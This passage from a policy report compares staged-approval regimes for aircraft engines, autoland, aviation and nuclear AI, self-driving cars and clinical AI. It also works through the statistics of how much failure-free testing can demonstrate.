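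Manufacturers can also win approval before an aircraft has any service record, a route that the FAA introduced with the Boeing 777. They must show that the new aircraft doesn't have the faults of earlier ones, and put it through demanding tests. EASA's version of the engine test runs for 3,000 cycles from take-off to landing, with the rotors deliberately unbalanced, and includes three simulated diversions. Engineers then take the engine completely apart. A single serious event in service can lead EASA to revoke the approval immediately. Approval without a service record depends on long experience of how engines wear out and on test rigs that can reproduce that wear.

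### When the rate rises

Each month, the FAA calculates the shutdown rate over the previous 12 months. In an example from the FAA, an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year. It can have seven shutdowns and stay below the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten such aircraft exceeds the limit after a single shutdown and stays over it for a year.

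Chance alone would often put the smaller airline over the permitted rate. If its engines failed at exactly that rate, it would expect 0.73 shutdowns a year and have about a 52% chance of at least one. An automatic penalty would hit about half of such airlines every year, including many that had done nothing wrong.

The FAA therefore does not revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. The airline must investigate each shutdown and report what it is doing to prevent another. If the FAA traces further shutdowns to a systemic problem in the airline's programme, it can shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline corrects the problem. When the worldwide fleet exceeds its limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers for a remedy. It can make that remedy compulsory or withdraw the aircraft type's approval. EASA adds that a single event may justify action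 even when the rate is within its target.

This is looser than the step-back rule in the invented grid company's gate, because a fleet does not automatically step back when it passes a set number. The Air Line Pilots Association asked the FAA what would happen to an airline that exceeded the limit, and at what rate. The final rule sets slightly higher rates for individual airlines, and exceeding one triggers a comprehensive review. A review is sensible because the measure is so noisy, but it depends on a regulator that can tell bad luck from bad maintenance and is willing to act against a large airline.

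Continental and United objected to the proposed definition of a shutdown because they feared it would count engines that their crews had never switched off. The FAA decided to count an engine that a pilot turns off, even briefly, and restarts, but not one that relights automatically. An engine that keeps running without delivering the desired thrust does not count either, although EASA still requires a report of it.

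### The arithmetic of losing both engines

EASA estimates the chance per flight hour of losing both engines for unrelated reasons as:

p = [2 × C × (T − t) × M × t] ÷ T

T is the planned length of the flight in hours, and t is the time needed to reach an airport after the first failure. C is the hourly shutdown rate in normal cruise, which is about half the overall rate according to manufacturers' data. M is the shutdown rate for the remaining engine, which is about twice the overall rate because that engine has to work harder.

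EASA gives the example of a 20-hour flight on which an engine fails halfway, ten hours from the nearest usable airport. If engines stop at an overall rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, C is 5 in a million and M is 20 in a million. The chance that either engine stops during the first ten hours is 2 × 5 × 10 in a million, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that the other then stops during the ten-hour diversion is 20 × 10 in a million, or 2 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives 2 in 100 million for the flight, and dividing by 20 hours gives one in a billion per flight hour, which is EASA's target for diversions longer than 180 minutes.

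Because the overall rate enters the calculation twice, halving it cuts the risk to a quarter. By the same reasoning, the FAA argued that aircraft whose engines had half the shutdown rate could fly routes with four times the exposure, measured as route length multiplied by average diversion distance. European regulators wanted the required rate to tighten gradually as diversions got longer, from 0.014 for three hours to 0.01 for ten. The FAA preferred a single rate of 0.01, low enough that other systems, such as cargo fire suppression, would limit diversion time.

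The multiplication is valid only if the first failure doesn't make the second more likely. If 1 in 100 first shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the chance of losing both engines this way during the flight in the example above would be 1 in a million, 50 times the figure for independent failures. Halving the number of first shutdowns would only halve this part of the risk.

Such causes have affected several airliners. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines after mechanics incorrectly installed the detectors that collect metal fragments from the oil. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. An Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel in 1983 after crews loaded too little, and an Air Transat A330 ran out over the Atlantic in 2001 because of a leak its pilots did not know about. Both landed safely without power. A worn engine can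 also fail because the crew demands more power from it after losing the other.

The FAA considers these shared causes, cascading failures and fuel exhaustion the biggest threat to long flights, however many engines the aircraft has. It addresses them with separate rules. One person should not service both engines at the same time, and crews must get a low-fuel warning while they can still divert safely. A regulator that looked only at the shutdown rate would have missed the most likely ways to lose both engines.

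### Automatic landing, from clear weather to fog

The FAA has compared its ETOPS approval of an aircraft design to the approval of autopilots for landing in very poor visibility. Both add a special permission to an aircraft that already has its basic certificate. The stages of landing approval depend largely on the decision height, at which the pilots must climb away unless they can see the runway or its lights.

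The decision height is at least 200 feet in Category I, between 100 and 200 feet in Category II, and below 100 feet in Category III, which may also have no decision height. The visibility required along the runway also falls, from about 550 metres in Category I to 300 in Category II and less in Category III.

Regulators require more redundancy when pilots have less time to intervene. An airliner on approach typically descends about 12 feet a second, so a pilot has roughly 16 seconds before touchdown at 200 feet and four at 50 feet. For the less demanding Category III landings, a "fail-passive" system may be enough. After a fault, it disconnects without throwing the aircraft off course, and the pilot takes over, usually to climb away. At the lowest limits, the pilot can no longer serve as the fallback, so regulators generally want a "fail-operational" system, which can complete the landing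 after any single failure.

Airlines build up a record in better weather first. European rules have typically required 30 approaches and landings with the system, or 100 if the decision height is below 50 feet. Crews can make these landings when visibility is good enough to take over by hand. The rules have also typically required six months of operation at one category before an airline moves to the next.

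An automatic landing in clear weather is good evidence of how the autopilot will perform in fog, because it follows radio beams and does not need to see the runway. Its task stays much the same in both conditions. There are exceptions. For example, a vehicle near the transmitter can distort the beam, so airports keep those areas clear in low visibility. Fog does change the inputs of an AI system that steers by camera, so 100 faultless drives in sunshine may be weak evidence of how it will drive in fog.

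### What an AI system shares with an engine

At the 0.01 rate, Defense Daily calculated, an engine shuts down on about one in 6,200 eight-hour flights. With 1,000 such flights a day, that is about one shutdown a week. At one double failure per billion flight hours, a flight would lose both engines to unrelated causes about once in 340 years. Regulators could not wait for that accident, so they counted single-engine shutdowns as a precursor, because these rarely hurt anyone by themselves but have a known connection to losing both engines.

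AI systems produce many possible precursors to accidents, such as proposals that an operator refuses, but nobody has an equation for calculating the probability of a blackout from refused switching proposals. AI errors can also be harder to notice than engine failures. A crew knows when an engine has stopped, but a hospital may not discover a missed tumour for a year. If a hospital counts only the errors its staff catch, its recorded error rate will fall when they stop checking carefully, even though the risk to patients has risen.

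A hospital also cannot safely multiply error rates as if they were independent when a second copy of a model checks the first, because both copies will tend to miss the same cases. Two different models may help, but someone would have to measure how often they fail together.

AI has an advantage in the size of the record it can build. A model that reads 200 scans a day in each of 500 hospitals handles 100,000 cases daily, and could build up a large record within weeks. But the average could hide poor performance at one hospital. ETOPS deals with this problem by tracking each airline as well as the worldwide fleet, and EASA wants experience in hot, cold, high and humid conditions before it calls a product mature. Engineers have a less complete list of the conditions that affect a model reading scans than of those that affect an engine.

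The record is also useful only while the product stays the same. Every approved ETOPS aircraft has a document that fixes its configuration, maintenance and procedures. EASA does not call a significantly changed design "mature" until that design has itself met the reliability conditions. The monthly updates that can make an AI model's readiness rating out of date would also make its operating record less useful.

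Compulsory reporting would be the easiest condition to copy, because it depends on law more than technology. American airlines must report an unplanned shutdown within 96 hours, and manufacturers must investigate any shutdown caused by their design. The regulation, as reproduced by the aircraft repair trade association ARSA (2024), also allows the FAA to let manufacturers report quarterly instead of monthly if their engines stay within the limit. A health regulator could require the same of hospitals and AI vendors, but it would first have to define a reportable error as precisely as the FAA defined a shutdown.

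## The stages regulators and researchers have written for AI

The rules and proposals now appearing for AI seldom set a numerical threshold like the engine shutdown rate an airline must meet to get approval for three-hour ETOPS diversions. Most define in detail how much authority a system has at each level but describe the required evidence only in general terms, so applicants and officials have to decide together how much is enough. California, which counts test miles, is the main exception.

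### EASA's levels of authority

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has written one of the most detailed schemes. In its concept paper of March 2024, which is guidance rather than law, the agency tells manufacturers what it expects to ask of systems that use machine learning. The scheme starts from the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues rated separately and adds a measure of authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

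The 2024 paper begins at level 1. A summary that EASA (2026) prepared for Asian and Pacific regulators also lists a level 0.

| Level | What the AI system does | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Every decision, with no direct contact with the system |
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information for the user | Full authority |
| 1B | Helps the user choose a course of action | Full authority |
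| 2A | Carries out actions, and makes decisions under the user's direction | Full authority, with the ability to check every decision |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them, and can renegotiate who does what | Partial authority, with the ability to intervene in every action |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Limited authority, used after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts | No role in the operation |

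Under EASA's levels, a system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or correct is at level 1B. A system that decides at the decision height to continue an automatic landing is at level 2A, provided the pilot can overrule it and climb away. A virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot and divides up the work is at level 2B. At level 3A, one operator might watch a fleet of drones and end the flight of any drone that raises an alert.

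Level 1B therefore matches the advisory stage, and level 2 covers most of the supervised stage. Shadow running and sampled review have no levels of their own.

The boundary between 2B and 3A will probably cause the most argument. At level 2 the user must be able to intervene in every decision or action, while at 3A the user can override the system only where safety requires it. But a pilot may have a switch that stops the system and still lack the time to recognise that they need to use it. If having the switch counts as being able to intervene, a manufacturer could describe a system as 2B when its pilots are only waiting for alerts. EASA accepts that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations. It doesn't say how to test this, but a simulator trial could be one way.

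Manufacturers classify their own systems and have to justify the result. EASA wants them to assume the higher level when in doubt. A system that performs several functions gets the highest level that any of them reaches. Manufacturers should classify whole tasks, such as descending the aircraft, because dividing a system into tiny functions can make it look more autonomous than it is.

An EASA level also differs from a stage because it stays the same throughout operation, reflecting the most the system can do. If a manufacturer builds a system that can fly the descent by itself, and an airline uses it only for advice during the first year, the system is still at level 2. The manufacturer needs the level 2 evidence before that year starts. An airline could add its own stages, but they would not reduce the evidence the manufacturer needs.

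### How the evidence grows with the severity of failure

EASA's scheme uses a system's assurance level as well as its authority. Aviation engineers set this level according to how much harm the system's failure could do. For equipment on aircraft, the scale runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect is minor. Air traffic software has a similar scale.

EASA treats the two measures as largely independent, so a level 1A system can be safety-critical. An AI display that leaves one aircraft off a controller's screen doesn't make decisions, but it could contribute to a collision. A hospital that judged AI tools only by autonomy would miss this kind of risk, because a tool that sorts scans into urgent and routine may look like a modest aid.

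The number of objectives a manufacturer must meet rises with both measures. Some require the manufacturer to define the operational domain, gather data that represents it, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and testing. Others concern the trained model, including a "generalisation bound", a calculated limit on how much worse the model might perform on new cases than on the cases it learned from. Once in use, the system must be able to detect inputs outside the conditions for which the manufacturer guaranteed its performance. Manufacturers also have to assess whether users will lose their skills and, if so, provide training.

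EASA sets few pass marks for these objectives. In one objective, it tells the manufacturer to define its own target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that its design assumptions still hold in service. This is reasonable because the guidance covers everything from corrosion inspections to automatic taxiing, and no single error rate would suit both. But two manufacturers with similar products could propose different thresholds, and EASA would have to notice the difference and decide whether it mattered.

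Under the paper's firmest gate, EASA will initially refuse applications that put machine learning in aircraft items at assurance levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. The agency says this is because it has little operating experience with its own guidance and some of the methods for meeting the hardest objectives do not exist yet. It plans to revisit the limit when people have gained experience, but does not say how much they will need.

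Experience at the lower levels may not show whether AI is ready for the higher ones. An engine's record on two-hour ETOPS routes still applied when it flew three-hour routes because it was the same engine. A model that suggests radio frequencies is a different product from one that lands an aircraft, so ten good years with the first would teach EASA a lot about how to review AI but little about the second model.

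Where nobody can fully explain or verify a model, EASA allows manufacturers to add a layer of protection. A separate monitor can check the model's output and switch to a conventional backup, or the crew can turn the function off. Manufacturers may use this layer to make up for gaps in the evidence about the model's training or its explanations, but not for an incomplete safety assessment.

The guidance also excludes systems that keep learning in service. It covers only models that are frozen at approval, and any later update falls under the rules for design changes.

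### What EASA has proposed since

Manufacturers can already seek approval case by case. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a product that the ordinary standards do not cover. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, has also used EASA's framework in a special condition for machine learning, because it found the European standards for small aeroplanes inadequate.

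EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover levels 1 and 2 and respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, but does not attach them to particular approvals. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, on subjects as different as pilots' licences and ground handling.

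When EASA's first proposal appeared, Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the expected year for the second. Comments on the first closed in March. Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that EASA still had to respond to the comments and publish the second proposal.

EASA is well behind its original timetable. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* described a plan to issue level 2 guidance in 2022 and level 3 guidance in 2024, with final rules for the first two levels by 2026 and for the third by 2028. The level 2 guidance arrived in 2024. EASA (2026) released a draft of the level 3 guidance in June, with comments due by 12 August. The original plan also included the possibility of large airliners flying with one pilot by 2030 and with none by 2035, dates that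 now look optimistic.

The June draft, Proposed Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the simulated grid agent described earlier. It also adds symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. The main new element is level 3, where the responsible person may be elsewhere or not involved at all.

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two kinds of oversight that the draft proposes for level 3. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only after an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system monitors the AI instead of a person. As with any AI that checks another, the two systems may miss the same cases.

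The draft would also give credit for a "net safety benefit". According to the blog post, a system that makes operations demonstrably safer could have its assurance requirement lowered by one level. An EASA board would decide, and the credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. The 2024 paper had ruled out reductions for items inside the AI part of a system, so the draft appears to loosen the rules.

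A good argument for the change is that certification has traditionally covered what happens when equipment fails but ignored the accidents the equipment prevents, which can keep a useful warning system out of the cockpit. But the benefit is hard to show before anyone uses the system. The draft allows for shadow operations as a source of service experience. These could show that a system would have spotted a hazard earlier than the crew did, but not whether the crew would have believed it.

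The products now reaching EASA fall well below level 3. The agency chose ten finalists from 50 submissions for a competition at its September conference. Ryan reports that one finalist, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews compare their options and leaves the decision to the pilot. That would be about level 1B by EASA's definitions.

### Nuclear plants: authority against consequence

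The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a similar scale of "notional" levels in its AI strategic plan, NUREG-2261, in May 2023. At level 0 a plant uses no AI. At level 1 AI offers insight on matters that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. At level 2 it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets each one and carries it out. At level 3 AI decides and operates under human supervision, and at level 4 it does both without supervision.

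The step from level 1 to level 2 differs from the others because it depends on the consequences of the AI's advice. The AI gives advice at both levels, but at level 2 bad advice could affect the reactor. The scale therefore combines how much authority the AI has with how much its mistakes matter, and has no obvious place for a fully autonomous system that does something harmless, such as ordering office supplies. The NRC expected higher levels to need more scrutiny but did not specify tests that a system would have to pass.

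In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles that assess a system's autonomy separately from the consequences of its failure. This is close to EASA's approach and better handles cases where the two differ. An AI that files maintenance records without supervision has high autonomy and usually low consequence, while one that advises operators during an emergency has little autonomy, but its errors could be serious. A plant manager using only the 2023 levels would know the second system needs more attention, but might also spend months reviewing the first.

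The NRC published a new AI strategic plan in September 2025 and held a public workshop in September 2026, partly on regulatory and technical considerations for using AI across the nuclear sector. The agency's web page *Super Intelligence* (2026) lists both among its accomplishments, along with a steering committee. None of the three is a gate that a plant could pass or fail. The page takes its title from an executive order of 29 September 2026, after which the agency began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The NRC says both terms cover the same technologies, so the label "SI-enabled" on a plant's monitoring equipment does not mean the equipment has become more capable.

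### What a driving level describes

The engineering society SAE International publishes the best-known levels for road vehicles in its J3016 standard. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car does all the driving within its operational domain, but a person must take over when the car signals. At level 4 nobody has to take over, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop. A level 5 car is not limited to an operational domain and can drive wherever a person could.

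The standard classifies a feature by what the manufacturer designed it to do, regardless of how well it works, though people often read the levels as a ranking of quality. An airport shuttle that follows one lane at walking pace can be at level 4, while a motorway assistant that has covered hundreds of millions of miles is still at level 2 if its driver has to watch the road.

J3016 also classifies vehicles under test by the level they are designed to reach. A prototype robotaxi with a trained driver ready to take over is still level 4 if its makers intend the finished system to be level 4, although it is at the supervised stage in this report's terms. A city official who hears that a company is "testing level 4 vehicles" knows what the company intends to build, but still needs to ask who is in the driver's seat and how often that person takes over.

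The driver of a level 3 car may also stop watching the road but must be ready to resume driving, a demand that level 2 and level 4 cars do not make. Moving from level 2 to level 4 through level 3 therefore does not steadily reduce the driver's burden. Some companies have gone straight to level 4 in a small area, so their stages expand the area rather than raise the level of automation.

### California's miles and safety cases

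In California, a manufacturer of self-driving vehicles needs one permit to test with a driver in the vehicle, another to test without one, and a further approval to deploy vehicles for public use. Under rules from April 2026, light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase and heavy-duty vehicles 500,000. The manufacturer must also describe its safety case.

A higher figure for trucks makes sense because a loaded American truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 20 times as much as a car, and needs much more room to stop. But weight alone does not justify a factor of ten or a starting point of 50,000 miles. Both distances are too short to show much about deaths, which occur on American roads roughly once every 80 to 90 million miles.

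A company with fifty cars, each driving 100 miles a day, could also reach 50,000 miles in ten days and might not meet any rain. The year of experience that ETOPS normally required included a winter. Because a count of miles does not guarantee varied weather, California's officials will have to look for it in the safety case and the test data.

Those miles measure the test driver as well as the system. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the changes the department made to its draft, the driver must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's response and the automated system, and be able to take over immediately. A good driver will sometimes brake before anyone can tell whether the system would have braked too, so some miles recorded as safe may have been safe only because of the driver.

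California used to collect some evidence of this, because companies had to report every time they switched off the automated system, including routine and precautionary cases. The new rules require a report only when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably. The California DMV concluded that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. They were also a poor way to compare companies, since a company could improve its figures by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in.

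The new measure has a different weakness, which is that the company makes the first judgement about what counts as a failure. If every sensor is working but the software misjudges a cyclist and the driver brakes, that could be counted as a system failure or as a sensible precaution. The airlines and the FAA had a similar dispute over engine shutdowns.

The safety case also leaves much to officials' judgment. The department wants a description of how the evidence supports the manufacturer's argument, but doesn't require all the evidence, which may be technical and very long. It chose not to prescribe a standard because it found no single one that covers automated driving. It also dropped the word "completed" because manufacturers have to keep revising the case as the system changes. These choices are practical, but a reviewer who receives only a summary may not see a weak test result that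 was left out. The department can ask for more information about incidents on public roads, and it receives operating data monthly or quarterly.

Driverless heavy trucks may use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, shippers and fuel stations. An earlier draft required companies to submit every such route, but the department dropped the requirement after companies objected that the list would be hard to maintain as they grew. A driverless testing permit lasts two years, and the term restarts when the department approves a change to the vehicle's operating limits. The company must submit test data with its request for the change, so widening the operational domain also requires passing an evaluation gate.

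### The UN driving regulations

In 2020 the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157, which let a car keep its lane by itself at up to 60 kilometres an hour on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, which in practice meant in motorway traffic jams. Two years later it raised the limit to 130 kilometres an hour and allowed automatic lane changes. Regulators could write detailed tests because the task was so limited, with surrounding cars mostly travelling in the same direction.

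A list of tests works less well for a car that drives through a city. The broader regulations adopted in June 2026 are based on a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring of vehicles in service. The safety management system is how the manufacturer finds, tracks and corrects risks from design onwards. Regulators assess it separately from the vehicle because a car that passed every test can become dangerous if the manufacturer ignores reports from its fleet. The FAA similarly approves aircraft and airlines separately.

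A company can meet California's mileage threshold by driving in easy conditions. The UN's approach, a safety case, can take difficult conditions into account, but a persuasive writer may make thin evidence look stronger than it is, and two national authorities may disagree about the same document. California now asks for both, which seems better than relying on either alone, provided its staff have time to read the safety cases.

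### Phases for clinical AI

Researchers have adapted the phases of clinical drug trials to AI. In *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment of artificial intelligence applications* (2025), Jacqueline You and colleagues propose four phases. The first examines safety, the second efficacy under controlled conditions, and the third effectiveness in wider use compared with existing care. In the fourth, the hospital monitors the deployed system.

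These phases add evidence and patients but do not necessarily give the AI more authority. A tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, might pass through all four and still only send alerts to a nurse. The hospital would need new evidence before letting the tool order antibiotics by itself, because the trials would have tested it only with nurses deciding how to act on its alerts.

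Another limit of the comparison with drugs is that a developer may retrain a model between the second and third phases, whereas the molecule in a tablet stays the same. The model's effect also depends on whether doctors notice its output, understand it and agree with it.

Early live studies examine those questions on a small scale. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting such studies, in 2022 after consulting 151 experts from 18 countries. It covers clinicians' first use of a tool in real care, after tests on records or in silent mode and before a large comparative trial. Its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Under the guideline, researchers should report how they trained users, how far users followed the AI's advice, what errors occurred, and whether anyone changed the system during the study.

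If doctors rejected 40% of a tool's recommendations in the first month and 10% in the sixth, the tool may have improved, the doctors may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking. If a study reports only the final accuracy, the people deciding at an evaluation gate won't know to check which of these happened.

DECIDE-AI, however, is a reporting guideline and sets no threshold that a tool must meet. A research team could follow all 27 items when reporting on a tool that should not be used, so the hospital still has to choose its own threshold. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is unusual in specifying how many cases doctors must review before supervision is reduced.

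### The research proposals, and which have been tried

Researchers have also proposed stages for other work, including the coding agents covered by *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel*. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers with Trusted Autonomy* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels of autonomy for security operations centres, where analysts sort through alerts about possible cyberattacks. It ties the levels to human roles and to a trust threshold for each task. Setting thresholds by task is sensible because disconnecting a hospital's server may be harder to reverse than closing a duplicate alert.

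*Safe-SDL* (2026) covers self-driving laboratories, in which AI chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the results determine what to try next. It focuses mainly on commands that are correctly written but physically dangerous, such as an instruction to heat a sealed flask. The proposed protections include a formally defined operational domain and a procedure that keeps the software's plan consistent with what the equipment has done.

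Another protection is a control barrier function, which slows a system as it approaches a limit. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may take only actions that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −a × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and a is a positive number the engineers choose. Suppose a reactor must stay below 80°C, so the margin h is 80 minus its temperature, and suppose a is 0.1 per minute. At 60°C the margin is 20 degrees and the temperature may rise by at most 2 degrees a minute. At 75°C it may rise by at most half a degree a minute, and at 80°C it may not rise at all.

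This gives a much firmer guarantee than a person watching a screen, but only against hazards that the engineers have included in the equation, and only if the equipment can do what the equation requires. For example, once two chemicals have started to react violently, turning off the heater may not stop the temperature rising. A laboratory still has to decide what record would justify promoting the AI to work with a new class of chemicals.

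The table compares what each scheme asks for before a system gains more permission.

| Scheme | What lets a system advance | Left to judgement | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's levels | Evidence scaled to authority and severity; no machine learning at the two most severe levels for now | Most thresholds, and when to lift the ban | Case-by-case certification projects |
| NRC's notional levels | No test attached | The evidence for every level | Planning |
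| California's driving rules | 50,000 or 500,000 miles in each testing phase, and a safety case | The variety of the miles and the strength of the case | Permits on public roads |
| UN driving regulations | A safety case and a safety management system, followed by monitoring | Whether the argument is convincing | Adopted in June 2026 |
| Clinical phases | A suitable study at each phase | The size of the study and its pass mark | Hospitals already run the separate kinds of study |
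| Mohsin and colleagues' security levels | A trust threshold for each task | How to set and measure trust | An illustrative case study |
| *Safe-SDL* | Limits on operation rather than a record to complete | When to widen the limits | Analysis of existing laboratory systems |

California has the longest practical experience with gates of this kind, since it issued separate permits for testing with and without a driver years before it added the mileage thresholds. Companies have moved through those permits on public roads, so the sequence is workable, but it is harder to tell whether the thresholds are set at the right level. California would learn most by checking whether vehicles from companies that barely passed later had more serious failures than vehicles from companies that passed easily.

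## How much a gate can prove

Whether a threshold such as California's is high enough is partly a question of arithmetic. A run of cases without a failure makes high failure rates implausible but provides little evidence about low ones, and a short calculation shows which rates the run makes implausible.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and that the cases are independent, so a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through one case without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

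p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call p the 95% upper limit because a system with a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below p.

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals uses 250 cases. If 250 renewals contain no harmful error, the upper limit on the harmful error rate is about 1.2%, or one renewal in 84. The table shows how often tools of different quality would pass a gate that allows no harmful errors.

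| True rate of harmful errors | Chance of passing 250 cases | Chance of passing 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 74% |

The shorter test stops most of the terrible tools but barely separates a good tool from one that is ten times worse. The longer test separates them, but it also rejects the good tool about a quarter of the time. If the hospital can wait for more cases, it could reject the good tool less often by allowing one error. One error in about 4,750 cases gives the same upper limit on the error rate as none in 3,000, and the good tool would pass that test 92% of the time.

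For road deaths, each mile can count as a case. A company that completes 50,000 miles without a death has shown only that its rate is probably below 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles. After 500,000 miles, the limit is 600. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) put the 2025 rate for all American traffic at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), so the two limits are about 5,500 and 550 times the ordinary rate. A vehicle 100 times as deadly as ordinary traffic would have a 95% chance of covering 50,000 miles without killing anyone. Test miles at this scale are still worth requiring because they can expose crude faults.

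### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Human drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles.

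That is the easier test, because it allows no deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

A larger fleet would gather the evidence faster, and 5,000 cars each driving 150 miles a day would cover 275 million miles in about a year. But a company with that many cars on the road has already passed the gate, so the evidence would come too late to inform that decision.

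Aviation software has a stricter target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

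Engineers who fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward may still face a long wait. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

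Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as engineers fix faults. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them first and are left with ones that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and engineers may need another long failure-free run before they can rule that out.

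Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a failure-free record should give someone with no prior opinion of the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give a 50% chance of a thousand more, but a 95% chance of only about 53 more.

Systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to Butler and Finelli's target takes only 1.3 years. Many AI models are like this. For example, a hospital can run a year of stored scans through a model overnight. But the test would require more than 400 million cases, and someone has to know the right answer to each.

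Another option is to design the operation so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants relied on separate protective systems for any further reliability they needed. By the 3/n bound, 30,000 representative test demands without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and an engineering team can realistically run that many.

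### Counting more frequent events

Road safety researchers can also count something more common than deaths, as regulators did with single-engine shutdowns under ETOPS. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that automated cars match them. The fleet of 100 cars could cover that distance in about a month.

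Peter Bishop, a software safety specialist, made this case on an engineering mailing list soon after the RAND report appeared. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), he pointed out that driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags, which keep many crashes from becoming fatal. Martyn Thomas's reply (2016) added the condition that the cars must drive in "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

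Crash counts are also a reliable guide to deaths only if the ratio of crashes to deaths stays stable. Human drivers have about 170 reported crashes for every death. An automated car might avoid most car-park scrapes but sometimes fail to detect a stationary lorry on a motorway. If it crashed half as often as human drivers but each crash was four times as likely to kill, it would cause twice as many deaths while appearing twice as safe by crash count.

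Takeovers by test drivers are even more common, but their link to deaths is even weaker. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept forecasts of takeovers for planning but reject them as a basis for safety decisions.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

A short record is more persuasive when there was already good reason to trust the system. Bayesian inference combines earlier belief with new evidence, but it usually requires an assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design target, and then calculates the result from the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement.

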